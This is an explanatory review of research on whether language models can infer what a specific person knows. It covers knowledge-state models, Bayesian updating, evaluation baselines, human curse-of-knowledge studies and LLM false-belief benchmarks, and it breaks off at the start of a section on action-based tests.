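# Whether language models can infer what a particular human already knows

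## What it takes to know what another person knows

When people explain something, they start from a guess about what the listener already knows, usually without noticing. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now explain things to people of many backgrounds, and researchers have studied whether these models can guess what a particular person knows, not just what readers in general know.

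A doctor and a patient might ask, in identical words, how to tell that a follicular lymphoma, a slow-growing cancer of the lymphatic system, has turned into the more aggressive diffuse large B-cell kind. Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026) use this case to introduce the problem in *KNOWSIM*. The doctor can follow a dense paragraph on symptoms and imaging protocols, but the patient may lack the concepts it assumes. In the researchers' simulation of the two conversations, the patient absorbs nothing from the first reply, while the doctor picks up one concept per turn. Because the questions are identical, a model needs other evidence about who is asking to suit its answer to each person.

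### The knowledge state

The doctor and the patient differ in their knowledge state: what one person knows, half knows, wrongly believes or has never met, concept by concept, at a given moment. Lee and colleagues give this idea a formal shape. They break the subject of a question into a set $V$ of concepts and draw an arrow from one concept to another wherever the first is a prerequisite, meaning that a person must understand it before they can understand the second. The knowledge state at turn $t$ of a conversation is then a labelling

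$$s_t : V \rightarrow \{\text{unaware},\ \text{struggling},\ \text{partial},\ \text{knows well}\}$$

and it changes as the conversation goes on. A good reply, on this account, brings in concepts that the person does not already know well, whose prerequisites they have, and in a quantity they can absorb in one turn. The arrows also help with inference. Someone who correctly discusses the result of a PET scan presumably knows what a PET scan is, so one observation can settle several labels at once.

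The four labels form a scale from less knowledge to more, though, and wrong beliefs fit badly on such a scale. *Inferring What the Student Knows in One-to-One Tutoring* (Person, Graesser and colleagues, 1994) describes two ways in which the tutoring software of the time represented a student. An "overlay" model treats the student's knowledge as a subset of the expert's. A "buggy" model also stores misconceptions and incorrect rules, which are not part of the expert's knowledge. For example, a patient who thinks that a "transformed" lymphoma is one that has spread to another organ has a different concept from the doctor's, not just a less complete one, and a reply that only adds detail will leave it in place. The simulated users in *KNOWSIM* do make mistakes about concepts labelled "struggling", but the label does not record which mistake.

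### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

Researchers have tested language models on at least three different tasks under names like "knowing what others know".

One task is to work out from a story what a character saw. For example, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, Ben moves them to a shelf, and the model must work out where Anna will look. This requires theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. But the story supplies all the evidence, and the answer follows from who was in the room when Ben moved the keys.

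Another task is placing a person in a group, such as novice or expert. The evidence is incomplete, so the answer is only probable. The groups are also coarse. For example, a haematologist and an orthopaedic surgeon are both doctors, but the surgeon may not have thought about lymphoma since medical school.

The lymphoma case requires an estimate of which concepts one individual has, which is more specific than either. A system's estimate of this kind about the person it is talking to is part of its user model. A group label is a reasonable starting point and will often be most of what a system has. But a model could answer every story about Anna correctly and sort every patient into the right group, yet be unable to tell which of two patients knows what a biopsy is.

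### What a person gives away

A chatbot usually has only text to go on. The person may state a role ("I'm a nurse"), but this does little more than place them in a group. Their vocabulary is suggestive, but people pick up words faster than concepts, and a patient five years into an illness may talk about that one illness much as a clinician does. An error can point to a specific wrong belief, unless it is just a typo. There is also some old, useful evidence from human tutoring about the two remaining sources, the questions people ask and the answers they give.

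Person and colleagues transcribed 44 sessions in which three graduate students tutored 27 undergraduates on a research methods course, and compared what the students said with their exam scores and final grades. The number of questions a student asked was a poor guide to achievement, and students with better grades asked slightly fewer. The share of questions that came from a gap in the student's knowledge was not reliably related to achievement. Questions that called for reasoning about causes, goals or procedures were associated with better exam scores (a correlation of 0.44), but they made up only 22% of what students asked. The best guide was the share of a student's answers that were wrong, vague or missing, which correlated at −0.52 with exam score and −0.49 with final grade.

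These figures come from 27 people on one course, and only a tenth of the exam items covered material from the tutoring sessions. So the correlations are evidence about estimating a student's overall level in the subject, and much weaker evidence about identifying whether the student understood a particular topic, such as interaction effects.

The tutors also often asked questions like "Do you understand?", which made up 35% of all their questions. Students said yes to 57% of these, said no to 7%, and didn't answer the other 36%. The share of yes answers had almost no linear correlation with exam scores (0.07). Students who said no more often tended to score higher (0.42), apparently because it takes some understanding to notice that you haven't understood something.

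That 36% is an example of a general difficulty. When a person does not mention a concept, they may have known it for so long that it seems not worth mentioning, they may never have heard of it, or they may have a shaky grasp of it and prefer not to show it. Person and colleagues list several reasons why students keep quiet in this way, including the loss of status from asking a bad question and a reluctance to impose on the teacher. Chatbot users leave far more concepts unmentioned. A one-line question about lymphoma might name two of the thirty concepts that a full answer would touch, and the model has to assume whether the user knows each of the other twenty-eight.

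### One word of evidence, worked through

A small calculation gives a feel for how much a single clue is worth. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose one in five people who ask about lymphoma are experts, so that before reading a message the chance that its writer is an expert is 0.2. Suppose experts use a certain technical term in 60% of their messages and everyone else in 30%, since patients copy terms from their pathology reports. A message arrives with the term in it. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, gives

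$$P(\text{expert} \mid \text{term}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.12}{0.36} \approx 0.33$$

Among a hundred people, 12 of the 20 experts use the term, and so do 24 of the 80 others. Use of the term doubles the odds that a writer is an expert, from 1:4 to 1:2, but only a third of the 36 people who use it are experts. With these numbers, a system that switches to specialist prose at the first technical word would misjudge the other two thirds.

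The estimate also changes slightly when a person does not use the term. Of the 64 people who do not use it, 8 are experts, so the estimate falls from 0.2 to about 0.13. Repeated uses of the term are hardly ever independent evidence. A patient who copied the word from a report will go on using it, so the later uses add little. If each use were independent, a second would raise the estimate to 0.5 and a third to 0.67.

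There is a further step from "expert" to a particular concept. Say 90% of experts and 25% of other people know what a raised level of the blood enzyme LDH means. Before the message, the chance that its writer knows this is 0.38. After the technical term it is 0.47, if the term bears on the concept only by way of the group. Now let the model ask directly. If 90% of those who know the concept would answer correctly, and 20% of those who don't would get there by luck, then a correct answer lifts the estimate from 0.47 to 0.80. One answer about the concept itself was worth far more than the word. (Bayesian knowledge tracing, a long-established method in tutoring software, repeats this kind of update over a student's whole record of answers.)

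### How to check an estimate

Researchers check an estimate of what someone knows against a ground truth, usually either a knowledge test or a self-rating. A test is slow, covers only the concepts someone wrote items for, and may teach the person something. A self-rating takes seconds but agrees only weakly with test results. A model that predicts self-ratings well has therefore learned to predict what people think they know, which can differ from what they actually know.

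They also need a baseline, the score of a trivial method. Imagine a hundred labels from a test, of which 70 are "knows", 20 "half knows" and 10 "never met". A program that answers "knows" every time is right in 70% of cases, so an accuracy of 70% is no achievement here. Macro-F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that makes this visible. For each label one computes precision (of the times the program gave this label, how often was it right?) and recall (of the cases that truly had this label, how many did the program find?), and combines the two:

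$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, with rare labels counting as much as common ones. A program that always answers "knows" gets an F1 of 0.82 on that label and 0 on the other two, so its macro-F1 is 0.27.

Even a high macro-F1 does not show that a program can infer what a particular patient knows. Suppose 90% of patients know what a biopsy is and 10% know what LDH is. A program that predicts that every patient knows the first term and none knows the second is right 90% of the time. Its macro-F1 is also 0.9, because the two labels are equally common over the whole set. The program does not need to use anything the patients wrote. It has learned which concepts are hard, which is useful for writing a leaflet, but it has learned nothing about any individual patient.

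An estimate of what a particular person knows has to get the exceptions right, such as the one patient in ten who does know about LDH, or the one who has never understood what the biopsy was for. The baseline is therefore the group average for each concept, and an estimate has to be more accurate than that average before it counts as knowledge of a person. If a model's estimates for two people in the same group can be swapped without becoming less accurate, they reflect only what the group knows.

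### How well people do it

People do not infer perfectly what someone else knows, so a language model should not be expected to either. In an influential account, the psychologist Raymond Nickerson proposed that people start from a model of their own knowledge and correct it for whatever they realise is unusual about themselves, which gives them a rough picture of what people in general know. They then adjust that picture for the groups the listener belongs to and for anything they remember about that listener, and keep adjusting it as the conversation provides new evidence. On this account, people typically stop adjusting too early, so their estimate stays too close to what they themselves know.

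One account holds that people start from their own knowledge when they estimate what others know. *Predicting others’ knowledge*, a paper reporting three experiments, proposes instead that people weigh whatever cues are available and salient, including their own knowledge, and shift the weights with the conditions of judgement. Both accounts accept that people's own knowledge can influence their estimates of what a less informed person knows, a tendency psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Tullis and Feder (2022) suggest that it may explain why teachers systematically overpredict what their students know, a pattern researchers have found across age groups and subjects. In their four experiments, reported in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, people studied trivia questions and estimated over several rounds what percentage of novices would know each answer.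 Tullis and Feder conclude that a person's own knowledge "consistently contaminates" such estimates.

The best-known demonstration uses a false-belief test, in which people read a story about a character who misses a change and then predict what the character will think or do. *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (Birch and Bloom, 2007) uses a story about a girl called Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. Her sister moves the violin to another container, then rearranges the containers so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Some adults read that the violin went into the red container, others only that it went into "another container". All of them gave the percentage chance that Vicki would look first in each container. Knowing where the violin went should make no difference, since Vicki doesn't know it was moved. Yet those who knew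 it was in the red container gave red an average of 34% and blue 59%, while those who didn't know gave red 23% and blue 71%. The effect disappeared when the violin went into a purple container that stood somewhere else. Birch and Bloom took this to mean that people's own knowledge affects their predictions about others when they have a plausible way to justify those predictions.

Later studies have found a smaller effect than Birch and Bloom did with about 50 people in each condition. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven larger experiments and estimated the difference at 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original. One of the seven showed no effect. *Replication of ‘The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning about False Beliefs’*, an unpublished study of 225 adults by Bridgers and Frank, also found no significant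 difference between readers who knew where the violin was and readers who did not. When adults read a short story, then, their own knowledge probably does bias their judgment of what a character believes, but only slightly. The evidence that the curse of knowledge matters in practice comes more from people's estimates of what others have learned, a task closer to the one an explainer faces.

Teachers are the natural comparison for that problem, because they see the same students for months. Kaufmann (2024), in *Teachers' judgment accuracy*, pooled 122 studies covering 85,878 students and found a correlation of 0.58 between teachers' judgements of academic achievement and a measured criterion, typically a standardised test score. Correcting for measurement error in both the judgements and the criterion raises the correlation to 0.65. Results vary considerably between studies, typically from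 about 0.42 to 0.74. A 2012 review by Südkamp and colleagues, whose 75 studies are among Kaufmann's 122, reported a mean correlation of 0.63 and a median of 0.53.

A correlation of 0.58 is respectable, and means that teachers' judgements account for about a third of the variation in students' scores. But a correlation measures whether teachers put students in the right order. A teacher who overestimated every student's score by twenty points could still have a perfect correlation, so the result is consistent with the habitual overprediction that Tullis and Feder describe. Most of these judgements also concern achievement in a whole subject, such as reading or mathematics, so they do not show whether a teacher knows which ideas a given student has and lacks.

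Research on one-to-one tutoring comes closer to that. Jeong, Siler and Chi took up the question in a 1997 conference paper, *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?*, and published a fuller analysis of tutoring data in 2004. In that analysis, tutors could use their own knowledge to judge how much of the correct account a student had, but they did very badly at working out what the student believed instead. They overestimated how much students had right and underestimated how much they had wrong. Teaching experience helps with the first, coarser judgement. Schoolteachers who act as tutors are better than university students at telling whether a learner's knowledge of a topic is low or high, and at estimating how many of its concepts the learner knows. In the lymphoma case, a tutor like those in the 2004 analysis would see that the patient knows little, but would quite possibly miss that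 the patient takes "transformed" to mean "spread".

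## Tests with stories about false beliefs

Most tests of whether language models can attribute knowledge to others are borrowed from child psychology. They are short, require only text, and have one right answer each. By 2024 the best models passed the standard versions about as reliably as adults do. People began arguing about what such results mean within weeks of the first positive one, and they still disagree.

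### Two stories written for children

The moved-object test has the same plot as the story of Anna's keys. In the classic version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The tester then asks where Sally will look for the marble. Children start to give the right answer, the basket, between the ages of four and six.

In the mislabelled-container test, a child looks into a crayon box and finds sweets. The child then has to say what someone who has not looked inside will think the box holds, and the right answer is crayons. In both tests the child knows something the other person does not, so a child who just reports the facts gets the answer wrong.

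Michal Kosinski adapted both tests for language models in early 2023. In one of his stories, a bag is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, but she reads the label. The model then has to complete three sentences, and Kosinski recorded the probability it gave each possible next word. In one sentence, Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of, which checks that the model has kept track of what is actually in the bag. Another begins "She believes that the bag is full of". In the third, which does not mention belief, Sam is delighted to have found the bag because she loves eating a food that the model has to name.

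GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, did well on all three. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) reports that the model gave a probability of 100% to popcorn as what Sam finds when she looks inside, 99% to chocolate as what she believes is there, and 82% to chocolate as what she loves eating. In Kosinski's moved-object story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 gave a probability of 98% to the basket as the place where John would look.

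Kosinski stated the paper's conclusion in its title, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. According to Discover Magazine's *Have AI Language Models Achieved Theory of Mind?*, GPT-3.5 got 90% of forty moved-object stories right, about as many as a seven-year-old. The 2024 journal version was more restrained. According to Keller and Eisenmann's *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks for that version, and GPT-4, a stronger model, solved about as many as six-year-olds do.

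In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) found that adults and models both scored at ceiling on false-belief stories. Scores were almost as high on newly written stories, where five of 51 people made a mistake, typically by giving a vague answer ("He'll look in the room").

One objection is that GPT-4 had probably seen the published stories in its training data and could recall the answers. Keller and Eisenmann report that when Chen and colleagues wrote a broader set of theory-of-mind tests from scratch, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on every task. Its high scores on Strachan and colleagues' new stories do show that it wasn't relying on memory of the exact wording. But a new story with an old plot is a weak test, because a model that has learned that the character in such stories looks in the first place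 mentioned can answer correctly without keeping track of what anybody knows. A surface pattern that gives the right answer like this is called a shortcut, and the next round of studies tested for shortcuts.

### Small changes that reverse the answer

Ullman's method was to change a story slightly so that the usual answer became wrong. In one version of the popcorn story, the bag is made of transparent plastic, so its contents are visible. The rest is almost unchanged, and Sam still finds the bag and reads the label. Because she can see the popcorn, she should believe that the bag contains popcorn, whatever is on the label. GPT-3.5 nevertheless assigned a 95% probability to her believing that it contains chocolate. It did better on the sentence about what she loves eating, with 58% for popcorn and 36% for chocolate. An earlier version of the paper had reported a wrong answer on this sentence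 too, and Ullman later traced the difference to a stray double space in the prompt.

Ullman made four changes to the bag story and four to the cat story. GPT-3.5 got the character's belief wrong in all eight.

| Change to the story | What the character should believe | GPT-3.5's probability for the wrong belief | Shortcut that would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% | Characters believe labels |
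| Sam cannot read | Nothing in particular | 98% | Characters believe labels |
| A trusted friend has told Sam about the popcorn | Popcorn | 97% | Labels outweigh anything else a character has heard |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | Popcorn | 87% | The last thing mentioned decides the belief |
| The cat is in see-through containers | The cat is in the new place | 94% | Anyone who was away believes in the old place |
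| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | The cat is in the new place | 97% | Anyone who was away believes in the old place |
| Mark phones John to tell him about the move | The cat is in the new place | 97% | Anyone who was away believes in the old place |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The cat is in the new place | 99% | Every character looks where the object is not |

The shortcuts in the last column are inferred from the errors. A wrong answer that fits a shortcut does not prove that the model used it, and eight hand-picked stories cannot show how often such errors occur. Ullman knew this but argued that it didn't matter much. If a machine gets a hundred problems like 5 × 5 right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, a 99% success rate is misleading, because the failure suggests that the machine never had a general method for multiplying. On this view, a few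 failures on altered stories should count for more than a high average on standard ones.

Shapira and colleagues turned the idea into a systematic stress test in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) On the transparent container, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right only 18.8% of the time, while guessing between the two options would have scored 50%. Scores that far below chance mean the models were following something in the story, most likely the label, rather than guessing.

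Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find the step at which the models went wrong. They took 14 stories about transparent containers and spelled out one inference at a time, running each version 20 times. GPT-4's accuracy was 20% on the original stories. Replacing "transparent" with "see-through" made no difference, and neither did adding that anyone could see inside. Accuracy rose to 40% when the story stated that the character looked at the container, and to 90% when it stated that she looked and recognised what was inside. GPT-3.5 reached only 54%.

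Pi and colleagues also tested whether any extra sentence about the character's mind would have the same effect, and found that it would not. GPT-4 scored 27% with the statement that she recognised what the label said, and 56% with the statement that she visualised the contents. They concluded that GPT-4 could reason about belief but did not make the ordinary inference that people recognise what they look at.

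That reading is fair, but it implies that GPT-4 failed to get from the evidence (the woman is facing a clear container) to what she knows (that it holds ice cream). A story which states that she has recognised the ice cream almost states what she knows, and leaves only the consequence to work out. Someone who explains things to strangers has to infer what they know all the time, usually from weaker evidence.

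### Missed conversations and adversarial stories

The early stories had two characters and one object, so a single rule could cover nearly all of them. Later benchmarks used longer stories and asked more than one question about each. In FANToM (Kim et al., 2023), the story is a conversation among several people. According to *PICTURE* (2026), one speaker leaves and later rejoins, missing part of what the others said. The model has to answer questions about what that person believes and list everyone who knows a given fact or could answer a given question about it.

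This is closer to real life than the marble story, since people learn most things by hearing about them. The scoring is also much stricter. A model gets credit only if it correctly answers every question of a given type about a conversation, so a shortcut that works for only some phrasings isn't enough. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reproduces scores from a 2025 comparison. On the strictest measure, GPT-4o got 11% and Llama 3.3 got 0%, while OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, got 44%. On the questions about who has access to a piece of information, GPT-4o got 33%, Llama 3.3 got 0% and o1-preview got 64%. But o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, got only 2% on the strictest measure, even at its highest effort setting.

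ExploreToM (Sclar and colleagues, 2025) automatically composes plots from simple events, in which characters enter, leave, talk to each other and move things. It then selects adversarial plots, meaning those likely to make a model fail. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that accuracy on such stories fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B.

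Sclar and colleagues selected the stories for difficulty, which partly accounts for GPT-4o's score of 9%. The score therefore does not mean that GPT-4o misjudges 91% of the situations in which somebody lacks a piece of information. Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model, got about 60% on another sample from the same dataset. The 9% does show that a program can readily produce simple stories, using only ordinary comings and goings, that a leading model of 2024 nearly always got wrong. The stories might be tedious for a person keeping track of who had seen what, but they involve no new kind of reasoning.

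The score of 60% comes from Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, who took the opposite approach and trained a model on the tests. They rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for correct answers to questions from FANToM, from ExploreToM, and from Hi-ToM, a set of template stories with up to four levels of nested beliefs (what A thinks that B thinks, and so on). Training on FANToM raised the score on its true-or-false style questions from 27% to 91.5%. But when the models had to list the people who knew something in the same kind of conversation, none of the trained models scored above 46%, compared with 43% before training. On OpenToM, a benchmark not used in training, every version scored between 57% and 62%, including the untrained model at 59%.

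The model did better on questions with more levels of nested belief. After training on one to three levels, it correctly answered 73% of one-level questions, 78% of two-level questions, 87% of three-level questions and 94% of four-level questions, although it had never trained on four. Deeper nesting makes a question harder for anyone who works out the beliefs, so the model has probably learned a pattern in how the templates generate answers.

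This result comes from one small model, and larger ones may well learn something more general from the same material. But it shows that a high score on a well-known benchmark can mean little if the training data included that benchmark or something like it. Ullman worried about this in 2023 and declined to publish a systematic generator of altered stories for that reason.

### Reasoning models and two stubborn stories

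De Haan and colleagues tested the next generation of models: GPT-5 at high effort, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini, and Anthropic's Claude both with and without its written reasoning. The standard tests were mostly too easy to show the models' limits. Every model answered three moved-object stories perfectly, and all but Grok did the same on three second-order versions, where the question is what one character thinks another believes. On a set of stories about lies, jokes, sarcasm and bluffing, the lowest score in any category was 0.67 out of 1, and GPT-5 made no mistakes. Two years earlier, most models had done worse than children aged seven to ten on tests from the same battery.

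They then wrote new stories following Ullman's principles, since the originals had been public for years and the models might have trained on them. The popcorn became toys in a shoe box labeled "nike shoes", and the cat became a flower. The scores cover seven of Ullman's eight kinds of alteration, with two questions for each. A model got one point for a right answer with sound reasoning, and half a point for coming close or for correcting itself when asked to explain.

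| Model | Ten questions on five kinds of alteration | Four questions on types 2A and 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 10 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 8.5 | 1 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 7 | 0 |

The first column shows a large improvement on GPT-3.5, including on the transparent box. The half points make some of the results look better than they are. In one story, Jake puts toys in the shoe box, closes it and writes a misleading label himself. Claude without reasoning answered that Jake believes the box holds shoes, on the grounds that the label would override his memory. When asked why, it changed its answer and got half a point. An explainer who misjudged a listener this way would usually finish the explanation before anyone asked a question that prompted a correction.

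In the second column, the five versions together earned a surprisingly low total of one point out of a possible twenty. In type 2A, somebody moves an object between see-through containers, and in type 2B, from the top of one thing to the top of another, so the person who comes back could see where it is now.

In one of the failed stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase and leaves too. Adu returns and enters the room, and "he doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away." The model has to complete the sentence "Adu will look for the flower on the ...". De Haan and colleagues want the answer "suitcase", since a flower on top of a suitcase is in plain view.

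But "the chest" may not be wrong. A man who has already seen the flower does not need to look for it, so the wording suggests that he has not seen it yet. The story also leaves out any mention of him looking around, which Ullman's version of this item included ("John looks around the room"). The line about what Adu doesn't know also suggests that he hasn't seen the flower, since it is the standard signal of a false belief. The answer to the second question, where Adu thinks the flower is, depends on whether the question refers to the moment he opens the door or a second later. Many careful readers would say the chest, but de Haan and colleagues did not test the stories on people. The set has at least one other doubtful item, in which a driver who cannot read comes to a road sign and the model has to say which way he will turn. GPT-5's answer scored zero, but the story doesn't give enough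 information to determine which way he turns.

De Haan and colleagues explain the failures differently, suggesting that the change is trivial only for someone who can picture the room. That may be part of it, but Claude's summary of its own reasoning suggests a simpler explanation. In it, Claude lists the events, calls the story "a classic false belief task" and gives the classic answer without considering whether Adu can see the suitcase. Such summaries don't always reflect what produced an answer. If this one is roughly accurate, though, Claude recognised the type of story and stopped checking its details, which is a fault even where the answer is defensible. GPT-3.5 also failed Ullman's see-through version when the text had John look carefully around the room, so ambiguity cannot explain every error of this kind. However, the evidence that the 2025 models fail on types 2A and 2B comes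 from only two stories, so it supports only weak conclusions.

Another table that de Haan and colleagues reproduce gives better evidence for the same suspicion. It shows scores on a reworded version of ToMi, an older set of moved-object stories, separated by whether the character's belief is false or true. The o1-preview model answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones. For o3-mini, more reasoning effort raised the false-belief score from 62.5% to 90.5% and then 99.5%, while the true-belief score fell from 65.5% to 38.5% and then 28.5%. By contrast, GPT-4o, without long reasoning, scored 38.5% on false beliefs and 80.5% on true ones.

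A program that always assumed the character's belief was out of date would get every false-belief question right and nearly every true-belief question wrong. Some of these reasoning models came close to this, and a test that used only false-belief stories would miss the problem. Not every model showed the pattern (o1's true-belief score rose with effort, from 37% to 49%, and DeepSeek R1 had 77% and 59.5%). In a conversation, the equivalent mistake would be explaining things that people clearly appear to know.

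### A human bias that GPT-5 lacks

So far, success has meant giving the logically correct answer, but people do not always give it. In Birch and Bloom's violin task, the curse of knowledge skewed adults' predictions of where the violin's owner would look first. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot gave the same task to OpenAI models for a chapter of *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. In 1,350 trials with different names, objects and colours, the models had to state the chance that the character would look first in each of four containers.

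GPT-5 assigned about 100% probability to the container where the character had left the violin, at every effort setting and whether or not the story revealed the violin's current location, so it showed no curse of knowledge. The older models did worse, but their errors did not follow the human pattern. GPT-4o-mini assigned the correct container between 12% and 35% and spread the rest across the others, as if the question were where the violin might be. GPT-4o assigned the correct container about 77% when the story revealed the violin's current location and 43% when it did not, which is the reverse of the human bias.

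This is desirable for some purposes. A tutor whose own knowledge never affected their judgement of a student would be better than most tutors. But the violin task measures only whether one fact from a story affects a judgement about a character in that story. GPT-5's result does not show whether the model's extensive general knowledge affects its estimate of how much a newcomer to a subject knows.

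In a separate experiment, Yongsatianchot tested how well the models predict real people by asking how the average person would answer the violin question. GPT-5 predicted that people would assign a probability of 80% to 85% to the correct container, but the people in Birch and Bloom's study had assigned it 59% to 71%. GPT-5's written reasoning mentioned that people's own knowledge would affect their answers in 15% to 21% of cases. More often, in 46% to 62% of cases, it cited research in which most people choose the original container, though that research generally used two containers rather than four.

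Later experiments found a weaker effect than Birch and Bloom did, so the exact size of GPT-5's error is uncertain. Whatever its size, predicting what somebody believes takes more than working out what they ought to believe given what they have seen, because people forget things and draw conclusions that do not follow.

### How much a failure proves

There have been two interpretations of the altered stories since 2023. Ullman's is that the models learned what false-belief tests look like, and that their failures on the altered versions show this. Kosinski had posed a choice between accepting that any model that passes the tests has theory of mind and giving up the tests as a measure of it. Ullman rejected that choice, arguing that people judge minds by what they know of how an answer came about as well as by the answer. A test can therefore be good for children and still prove little about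 a system that has read thousands of versions of it.

The other interpretation is that models can track beliefs but fail the altered stories for some other reason. Pi and colleagues' results support this, as does the improvement from GPT-3.5 to reasoning models. De Haan and colleagues argue that older models already had most of the ability, and that training in reasoning made newer models better at finding the right line of thought despite distractions.

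Human data give this reading some support. Ullman's argument assumes that people would cope with the alterations, which is surely right for most of them. But Strachan and colleagues' study included altered stories, and Sahin and colleagues point out that adults sometimes failed those too. If an adult can misread a story about a glass chest without lacking a theory of mind, then a single error of that sort by a model proves less than the multiplication example suggests. Being right only 20% of the time on a question with two options is harder to excuse, because it doesn't resemble the occasional slips that people make.

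*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) provides more direct evidence, using stories designed to block the obvious shortcuts. In one, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model has to say what colour Carol thinks the cup is. It can't simply copy the only colour mentioned, because the story mentions both, and repeating the latest colour works only half the time, because the order of the two painters varies at random.

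The precautions mattered. Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, scored 87%, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on who painted last. On a harder item about nested beliefs, a model of the same size scored 94% when the story mentioned one colour and 28% when it mentioned two. Three models with around seven billion parameters, still small by current standards, solved the story about Carol in either order. So at least this simple kind of tracking is not just copying or repeating the last word, and models could do it well before they became good at FANToM. Sahin and colleagues traced success on the moved-object test to general-purpose mechanisms that also detect when a photograph or a variable in computer code no longer matches the current state.

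Blocking those two shortcuts still leaves others. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) points out that words such as "sees", "believes" and "thinks" can let a model find the answer by keyword. The story about Carol also contains such words.

A model can also answer a question correctly while misunderstanding other beliefs in the story. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly says Bob will look for a ball in the box, where he last saw it, but gets wrong what Bob thinks Alice, who moved it, believes. The researchers had models write out every character's beliefs in 895 short stories, rather than answer one question per story. The models then labelled each belief, for instance by whether it was private to one character or shared. The best model reached an F1 of 0.62 on finding the beliefs and 86% accuracy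 on labelling them. Models were particularly weak at deciding who had access to which information. The reference answers came from another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers chose by comparing its output with human annotations of 21 stories. Some of the apparent mistakes may therefore be errors in the reference answers.

According to Steele and colleagues' summary, Riemer and colleagues (2025) object that the benchmarks presuppose a self-consistency that language models lack. When a child says that Sally will look in the basket, a psychologist assumes that the child would also act on that belief, for example by waiting for Sally near the basket, so one short answer from a child is informative. A model can state correctly what a character knows and then fail to use that information. If Riemer and colleagues are right, even a perfect score on every story in this section would not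 show how the model would treat somebody who lacked a piece of information.

Most of the models in these studies date from 2023 to 2025. No false-belief scores seem to have been published yet for models released in the second half of 2026. Earlier failures disappeared quickly, so GPT-4o's 9% and GPT-5's trouble with the flower are poor guides to the limits of current systems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), from October, still describes frontier models as level with people on many of the tests but prone to fail after simple changes in format. The newest models may well get all of Ullman's stories right, in which case the dispute would move to new alterations, as it has each time so far.

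### What the story gives away

Story tests still have a limit in their design that better models cannot remove. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these tests, in which the test-taker is a third-party observer, with games, in which the player takes part in the interaction. The observer has a great advantage, because the story states who saw what, and the observer can usually ignore whatever it leaves out. A reader of the Sally story, for example, doesn't have to consider whether a neighbour told Sally about the marble. A chatbot has no such account of what its user has read and heard over a lifetime.

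The stories also treat access to information as knowledge of it. If Carol sees Anna paint the cup blue, Carol knows that it is blue. In FANToM, a person who was present for part of a conversation knows what the others said during that part. This works for the colour of a cup but works badly for concepts. A patient may hear every word of a doctor's explanation that a lymphoma has transformed and still go home thinking that it has spread. By the rules of a false-belief story, that patient knows about the transformation.

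The characters in these stories have no knowledge beyond what the plot gives them. Sally and Anne could swap roles, or a retired surgeon could replace Sally, and the correct answers would stay the same as long as the person in the same role left the room. Because the characters are interchangeable, these tests cannot measure whether a model can tell two people apart.

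## Tests in which the model must act on what another party knows

A nurse may know that a patient has not yet heard their biopsy result, and would say so if a colleague asked. The same nurse can still walk into the room and ask how the patient is taking the news, because that knowledge does not come to mind.

Riemer and colleagues objected to story tests on the grounds that a language model can fail in much the same way. A question such as "What colour does Carol think the cup is?" already points the model to Carol's knowledge. Nobody asks that question in a conversation, so the model has to consider the other person's knowledge unprompted and adjust what it writes to fit. Several researchers have therefore built tests in which a model has to predict, choose or speak based on what somebody else knows.

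### Mary buys the mouldy chips

The simplest of these tests uses two-sentence stories. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 of them. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model then answers three separate questions: whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable. The correct answers are that she is unaware, that she will pay, and that paying was reasonable.

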